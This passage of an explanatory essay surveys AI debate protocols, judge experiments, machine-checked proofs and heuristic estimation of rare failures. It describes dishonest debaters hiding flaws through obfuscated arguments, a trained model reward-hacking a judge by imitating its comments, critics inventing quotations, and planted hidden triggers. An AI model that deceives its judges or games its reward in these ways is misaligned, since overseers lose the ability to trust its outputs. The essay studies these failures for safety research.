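The debaters play perfectly. To find a wrong half every time, Bob has to know the true counts. The number of steps in the fastest counting method the paper cites grows roughly with the square root of the range, so counting the primes up to 10¹⁰⁰ would take about 10⁵⁰ steps.

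The theorem also assumes that the judge makes no mistake at the last step. Suppose the judge is right about every number up to 16 except 9, which it thinks is prime. Alice can then claim that there are seven primes and place the extra one at 9. All her other counts are true, so Bob has nothing else to attack and loses. The judge is right about 15 of the 16 numbers but still gets the total wrong, because a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards the one mistake. Irving and colleagues suggested that debate works once judges are good enough, and that experiments must show whether people are. The example suggests that a judge's average accuracy is a poor test of whether the judge is good enough.

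Finally, the question must break down into parts the judge can check. Counting breaks down this way, but people often reason with concepts nobody knows how to formalise, or weigh many pieces of evidence at once.

The paper's only formal experiment used an imperfect judge, an image-recognition program that was given six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge identified 59.4% of digits correctly. In the debates, an honest and a dishonest player took turns revealing pixels, both using a computer search to choose their moves. The honest player won 88.9% of the time if the dishonest player had to commit to one digit in advance, and 74.4% if it did not. Neither player could lie about a pixel, which made the game easier for the honest player than an ordinary argument would be.

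### A flaw that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics problems. They found several dishonest tactics and changed the rules to block them. For example, a debater could use an ambiguous word and decide later what it had meant. The new rules let the opponent question a copy of the debater that did not know how the argument had developed after the debater used the word. If the debater was human, a teammate took the place of the copy.

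They could not fix one problem, which they called *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater can give a long argument that both debaters know is wrong, even though neither can find the error. Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. Fast tests show that it is not prime, but nobody has a practical way to find its factors. A debater who claims that it is prime can argue that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but to keep identifying a false one as the ranges are split further, the opponent would need to be able to find a factor.

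A judge might learn to distrust this particular argument, but a dishonest debater can make others with a general recipe. Suppose F is false and neither debater can tell whether A is true. The dishonest debater supports F with two claims, "A" and "if A, then F". If A is false, the first claim is false, and if A is true, the second is. The debater can support each of these with two more claims in the same way, and exactly one of the resulting four is false. Ten rounds produce 1,024 claims, one of them false. An honest opponent who challenges claims at random will find the false one in about one debate in a thousand.

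The judge cannot reject every long argument in which nobody can point to an error, because an honest debater may also need a long chain of steps, and a dishonest opponent can insist that one of them must be wrong without saying which. In the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano found no reliable way to tell such honest arguments from dishonest ones.

The 2018 theorem is still true, but it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could work out which of the 1,024 claims is false. It therefore does not rule out obfuscated arguments when debaters have limited computing power. Barnes and Christiano had never expected real debaters to have unlimited power, but they had hoped that a capable system could use its own concepts to find the flaw. They now thought this too optimistic. They argued that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in a smaller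 class called MA, roughly those whose whole proof is short enough to write out and check. The transfer assumption therefore failed. Researchers had known for years that perfect play might be infeasible, but the trials showed that people could readily produce such cases in ordinary arguments.

### Two repairs and what they assume

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates in which an honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, Alice writes out her whole argument, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks that step. Alice can no longer hide an error, because Bob can check every step.

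Suppose Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study because of its methods. She estimates that 75% of people would agree that the study is flawed. If Bob objects, human raters look at only that study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

This repair adds three assumptions:

- A complete argument that people could check must exist and be short enough to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that it may be infeasibly long even when the AI system's own computation is short.
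- The debaters must be able to predict human judgements accurately.
- If human judgements vary, the conclusion must not be too sensitive to them. When the probability of a "yes" from the raters shifts by at most one percentage point on every question, the probability of the final answer may shift by at most K points.

The number of human judgements then depends on K but not on the length of the argument. With the constants printed in the paper, the judge still needs about 20 million samples of human judgement on the disputed step when K is 1. The machine-checked version of the theorem has different constants, and the proof was meant to show only that the number of samples stays fixed as arguments get longer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens if the judge is consistently wrong about some questions, as in the example with the number 9.

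*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's role to avoid writing out the whole argument. Alice still divides her claim into smaller ones, but Bob only estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one of these claims and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim, and at the end the judge's answer shows how far off Bob was.

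In the argument with 1,024 claims, Bob can rate each of the first two claims as 50% likely to be false, each of the next four as 25%, and so on. By the tenth round his estimate is 1 in 1,024. The claim Alice has reached is almost certainly true, so Bob's error is tiny and she gains almost nothing. Bob now wins when neither side can find the flaw.

A dishonest Bob could use the same method against a sound argument by casting a little doubt on every step. The new protocol therefore works for an honest Alice only if her argument is *stable*. This means that if each supporting claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance, for some fairly small number ρ. Suppose a conclusion holds if most of nine studies support it, and six do. It fails only if at least two of those six are wrong, so ρ is 6/2 = 3, and a 10% doubt about each study makes the conclusion at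 most 30% likely to fail. If an argument needs all nine of its steps, ρ is 9 and the same doubts could add up to 90%.

The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. This rules out long mathematical proofs, which the paper suggests leaving to proof-checking software. An honest Bob can defeat a false argument even if it is unstable, but the theorem proves only that a good strategy for Bob exists. The procedure for constructing it requires the correct answers, so nobody can run it, and training would have to find the strategy some other way. The bound on Bob's effort also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims at each step. With nine claims, this factor is about 134 million.

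The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using the probability of each claim given the others. The corrected definition uses the probability of each claim separately. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the mistake and fixed it.

### Experiments with human and model judges

Most early experiments compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges in 2023 and 2024 were more accurate with debaters than with a consultant that had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The gains were clearest when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, so debate may help mainly by bringing out hidden facts. But supervising a more capable system also requires help with reasoning that the judge can see but not follow.

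In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) hid no text from the judges. They tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technical topics, such as the dangers of mirror life. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, while with a consultant it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. The gain from debate is real but modest, since guessing would give 50% and the debate group started lower, with more room to improve. With weighted votes from several judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

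Model judges gave mixed results in the same study. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the fall was not statistically significant.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such differences. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, where debate scored 7 to 16 points higher than consultancy on a measure that weights right and wrong solutions equally. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. With only five combinations, this explanation is still a hypothesis.

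Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference in that study. But the analogy with PSPACE rests on a theorem that needs many rounds of challenge and reply. One criticism of one answer corresponds to a game of two moves, so an experiment in which a single criticism gives all the benefit tests very little of the theorem.

Training with debate is closer to the original proposal. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions, with a weaker model as judge. When the judge scored solutions without a critic, the trained model learned to fool it, for instance by inserting text that imitated the judge's comments. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with 77.3% for a model trained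 on the correct answers. Avoiding the later fall is more useful than raising the peak by two points, because without an answer key nobody knows when to stop training.

The same experiments cast doubt on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In early runs the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length, until Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. They think a critic will fool the judge unless such limits prevent it. When they weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the other side reply then made the judge more reliable, which is some evidence that longer debates can help. All the problems had checkable answers, and Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive but wrong arguments may be much harder to detect on questions of value or in open-ended research.

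### Building a safety case on debate

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out what such an argument would need for a system trained by debate, and acknowledges that it remains unclear whether debate works with computationally limited debaters. Elasky and colleagues summarise the case as requiring a trustworthy reward from debate, along with assumptions about obfuscated arguments, whether training converges, and whether it explores enough possible behaviour. The sketch says that future theory and experiments must support these conditions. The paper on prover-estimator debate adds that judges' systematic errors and information hidden in a debater's claims are unsolved problems, and that the full case "has a lot more holes to fill".

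The sketch mainly covers low-stakes settings, where a few bad actions cannot cause a disaster. This fits the available theorems, since the guarantee for prover-estimator debate only limits the share of questions that a trained system answers wrongly, under the assumptions above. If that share were 0.5%, the system could still get 5,000 of a million questions wrong, and the theorem allows those to be the most important ones.

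*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally, because researchers have tended to write them to justify systems that already exist. Industries with long experience of safety engineering use a safety case throughout a system's life to look for hazards and reduce them. For debate, this would mean looking for ways to fool the judge while developers are still designing the training method.

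## Making arguments rigorous: machine-checked proofs and graded heuristic estimates

A computer can catch errors like the one in the first prover-estimator theorem more reliably than human readers can, but somebody must first write the proof in a form the computer can read. This used to take so long that few people did it. Georges Gonthier and 14 colleagues needed six years to write out the proof of the Feit-Thompson theorem, a result about finite groups, and finished in 2012. AI systems now do much larger jobs of this kind in weeks.

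### What a checked proof costs and what it buys

A *proof checker* such as Lean has a small core called the kernel. The user writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in Lean's language, and the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. A textbook might state that n is even because n² is even, without proving it. Lean rejects that step until the user proves it or cites a proof from a library such as Mathlib. A reader therefore doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the proof, whether a mathematician or an AI system.

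In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents running on its AI model, Claude, wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. They produced about six billion tokens (word fragments), which would cost about $300,000 at $50 per million, the price of a comparable public model. A researcher occasionally told the agents what to work on next.

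Few mathematicians doubted Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles's first proof, from 1993, had a serious gap, but a human reviewer found it within months, and Wiles repaired it before publishing in 1995. Anthropic reported no errors in the published proof. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise a proof of the theorem, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

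The classification of finite simple groups was a more revealing test. It lists the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries, much as the periodic table lists the elements. About 100 mathematicians wrote its proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Most of the errors found were misprints, wrong table entries and forgotten conditions, but 34 departures from the published work were more significant.

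The worst problem was in a 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which mathematicians use to show that nothing is missing from the list. The proof relied on an assertion that has counterexamples, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. Axiom's team proved the theorem another way, so the classification stands. The false step survived for 40 years without leading to a false theorem, whereas some of the Italian geometers' errors did lead to false theorems. This is some evidence that experts' conclusions can be more reliable than their written proofs, at least for a theorem that many people have used for decades.

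New results have no such record. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. But Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, warns readers to run some tests before relying on Lean code written by AI.

Lean is itself software and can have bugs. Its reference manual, Lean (2026), records one, fixed in July 2026, that let a malicious program get any statement past the kernel, including a false one. A correct proof may also be a proof of the wrong statement. Suppose a file defines "simple group" with two conditions that accidentally contradict each other. Every theorem that begins "for every simple group" is then true, because no group meets the definition. Anthropic guarded against this by using a program to confirm that its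 statement of Fermat's Last Theorem matched the one in Mathlib. *FormaTheoria* (2026), another project on the classification, states some theorems using only concepts from Mathlib. For the Feit-Thompson theorem, a reader needs to check only three concepts: a finite group, an odd number of elements, and solvability.

### A precise assumption that was false

A checker can also confirm a theorem that rests on an unproved assumption, but only in the sense that the conclusion follows from the assumption. Computer scientists have proved many theorems that assume the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999.

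The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be true at once. Each condition involves three yes-or-no variables, as in "a or b or not c". Trying every combination of values for n variables takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, which is about a billion for 30 variables. Cleverer algorithms take fewer steps, but under the hypothesis there is some number c greater than 0 for which every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. A stronger version, SETH, covers longer conditions and puts the limit close to 2ⁿ. Both hypotheses have exact definitions, unlike Dirac's δ.

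In October 2026 AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted ETH, and with it SETH. Lance Fortnow lists results that depended on them in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026):

- Finding the largest set of mutually connected points in a network of n points takes time exponential in n.
- Finding such a set of k points takes roughly as long as checking every set of k points.
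- Given n strings of 0s and 1s, deciding whether some two of them never have a 1 in the same place takes about n² steps, if the strings are long enough. (This result needed SETH.)

SETH was also needed to show that no algorithm can compute the number of edits separating two texts much faster than the standard method, whose running time grows with the square of their length. Fortnow points out that consequences of a false hypothesis can still be true, so some of these claims may survive, but they need new arguments. The theorems of the form "if ETH is true, then …" are still correct, but they no longer support their conclusions.

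People had believed ETH for fairly weak reasons. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch reproduces a note from two years earlier about ETH and two similar conjectures, on finding three numbers that add up to zero and on finding shortest paths. The note gives two reasons for believing them: many people had looked for faster algorithms without success, and Gasarch thought none existed. AI systems refuted all three conjectures within weeks. The failed searches were evidence about what people could find, and AI systems could search differently. A fourth conjecture that Gasarch favoured, Unique Games, turned out to be true. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow had acknowledged that nobody could be completely confident of SETH, but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it soon.

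The refutation itself is an asymptotic result. OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2^(Crn) steps, where C is a constant and

r = log log n / √(log n).

As n grows, r tends to 0, so Cr eventually falls below any positive c. But with logarithms to base 2, r is still ½ when n is 2²⁵⁶, far more variables than any computer could store. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the paper's own settings that the algorithm tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (conditions). The algorithm therefore does not help anyone solve a real 3-SAT problem faster, although theorists have lost a premise.

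### Checking theorems about AI

Researchers have machine-checked several theorems about idealised AI systems. Duclaux and colleagues checked theorems about programs that read each other's code. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate as an AI safety method, wrote a Lean proof that a version of doubly-efficient debate works when human judgements vary. The proof represents human judgement as an *oracle*, which assigns each question a fixed probability of the answer "yes". Lean can confirm that the honest debater usually wins if people behave like the oracle, but it cannot check whether they do, because the file contains only the oracle. For example, a tired judge might answer differently in the evening, or a debater's choice of words might affect the answer.

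For ordinary software, the gap between the proof and the real system can be much smaller. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The processor runs compiled code, so a bug in the compiler, the program that translates source code, cannot invalidate such a proof. The remaining assumptions are that the processor works as specified and that the chosen properties are the ones that matter.

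A neural network is also a precise mathematical object, but it is hard to state in Lean what it would mean for a network not to deceive its users. Proofs are difficult even for simple properties. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of tiny networks trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. Understanding how the networks worked let them shorten the proofs, but small errors without any pattern were an obstacle. Suppose a calculation contains 10,000 errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. A proof that uses no other information about the errors must allow for a total error of 100. If the signs are independent and equally likely, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically about 1.

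### Estimates that assume independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, wants to make the second kind of reasoning precise. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu start from mathematicians' common habit of treating two quantities, X and Y, as unrelated until somebody finds a connection. Under that assumption, the average of XY is the average of X times the average of Y.

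Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. For example, we can estimate how many pairs there are below one million. Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, and ln 1,000,000 is about 13.8. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, about one number in 13.8², or 191, would start a pair, which gives about 5,200 pairs.

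This estimate uses the density of primes at one million for the whole range, but primes are more common among smaller numbers. Averaging 1/(ln n)² over the range instead raises it to about 6,250.

The next step is to correct for dependence. Two unrelated numbers are both odd a quarter of the time, but n and n + 2 are both odd half the time, so the estimate doubles. Two unrelated numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability 4/9. For n and n + 2 the probability is only 1/3, so we multiply by ¾. The correction for any larger prime p is

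(1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)²,

which is 15/16 for p = 5 and gets closer to 1 as p grows. All the corrections together multiply the estimate by about 1.32. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood published this formula in 1923.

| What the estimate takes into account | Pairs below one million |
|---|---|
| Density at one million | 5,200 |
| Average density | 6,250 |
| … and divisibility by 2 | 12,500 |
| … and by 3 | 9,370 |
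| … and by 5 | 8,780 |
| … and by all other primes | 8,250 |
| True count | 8,169 |

The final estimate is within 1% of the true count, although the calculation does not prove any limit on the error.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu want an algorithm, which they call a *heuristic estimator*, that takes any precisely defined quantity and a list of arguments and returns an estimate of that quantity. It would start by assuming independence and revise its estimate as people supply arguments. Unlike a correct proof, such an estimate can be overturned by a new argument. They proposed partial methods, such as tracking averages and correlations through a calculation step by step, but did not find an estimator that met all their requirements.

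Researchers hope to use heuristic estimates for failures that are too rare to find by testing. Suppose an AI system does something disastrous only when two unusual conditions occur together, and each occurs in one input in 100,000. If the conditions are independent, the risk is one in 10 billion, and a million tests would show each condition about ten times but probably never both together. If they always occur together, the risk is one in 100,000. A useful estimator would therefore have to account for anything in the network that connects them.

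### Progress and objections

ARC's later work has clarified the requirements but has not produced a general estimator. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), by Christiano, Jacob Hilton and colleagues, argues that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it can calculate that its estimate of 50 is probably 5 too low, it should output 55 instead. The paper studies several ways to formalise this principle and finds obstacles to one of them, zero average error, even in two fairly simple estimation problems.

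Gabriel Wu and Hilton tried a practical version in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They used language models small enough that they could find the true probabilities by very extensive sampling. One group of methods searched for inputs that produced the rare output and corrected for having searched. The other group, which is closer to ARC's programme, modelled the network's internal activity and extrapolated to rare cases. Both did better than ordinary sampling with the same computing budget, but the search methods did best.

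The programme also depends on explanations existing. Neyman stated a conjecture about this in *A Computational No-Coincidence Principle* (2025). A reversible circuit that scrambles 30-bit strings has about a million inputs that end in ten zeros. If its outputs looked random, about 1,000 of those inputs would give outputs that also end in ten zeros, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if none did. Neyman conjectures that whenever none do, in circuits of any size, there is a short explanation that a fast program can check, and that the same program would reject every supposed explanation for 99% of random circuits. Like ETH, the conjecture is precise, and researchers could put a lot of work into its consequences before learning whether it is true.

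One objection to heuristic estimates is that nobody knows when the list of arguments is complete. Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes is an example. There are about N² pairs of whole numbers a and b between N and 2N, and a number the size of a³ + b³ is a cube with a probability of very roughly 1/N². On the presumption of independence, we should expect about the same number of solutions to a³ + b³ = c³ each time N doubles, and infinitely many altogether. In fact there are none, for a reason much harder to find than a rule about divisibility by 2 or 3.

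A dishonest person can also use an incomplete argument to mislead. In the table, accounting for divisibility by 2 is correct, but it changes an estimate that was 24% too low into one that is 53% too high. Someone who wanted a high figure could stop there without having said anything false. A proof checker prevents this by rejecting incomplete proofs.

Assuming independence is also riskier for AI systems than for primes, because training can connect parts of a network in ways that matter only in rare situations, and someone can deliberately plant a hidden trigger. An estimator that has not been given an argument about such a connection would report a low risk. ARC hopes to address this by finding the arguments during training, alongside the network. Nobody knows whether this is possible for large networks. The rarest failures also make the estimates hard to test. Mathematicians can check Hardy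 and Littlewood's formula against an actual count, but nobody can do the same for disasters expected once in 10 billion uses.
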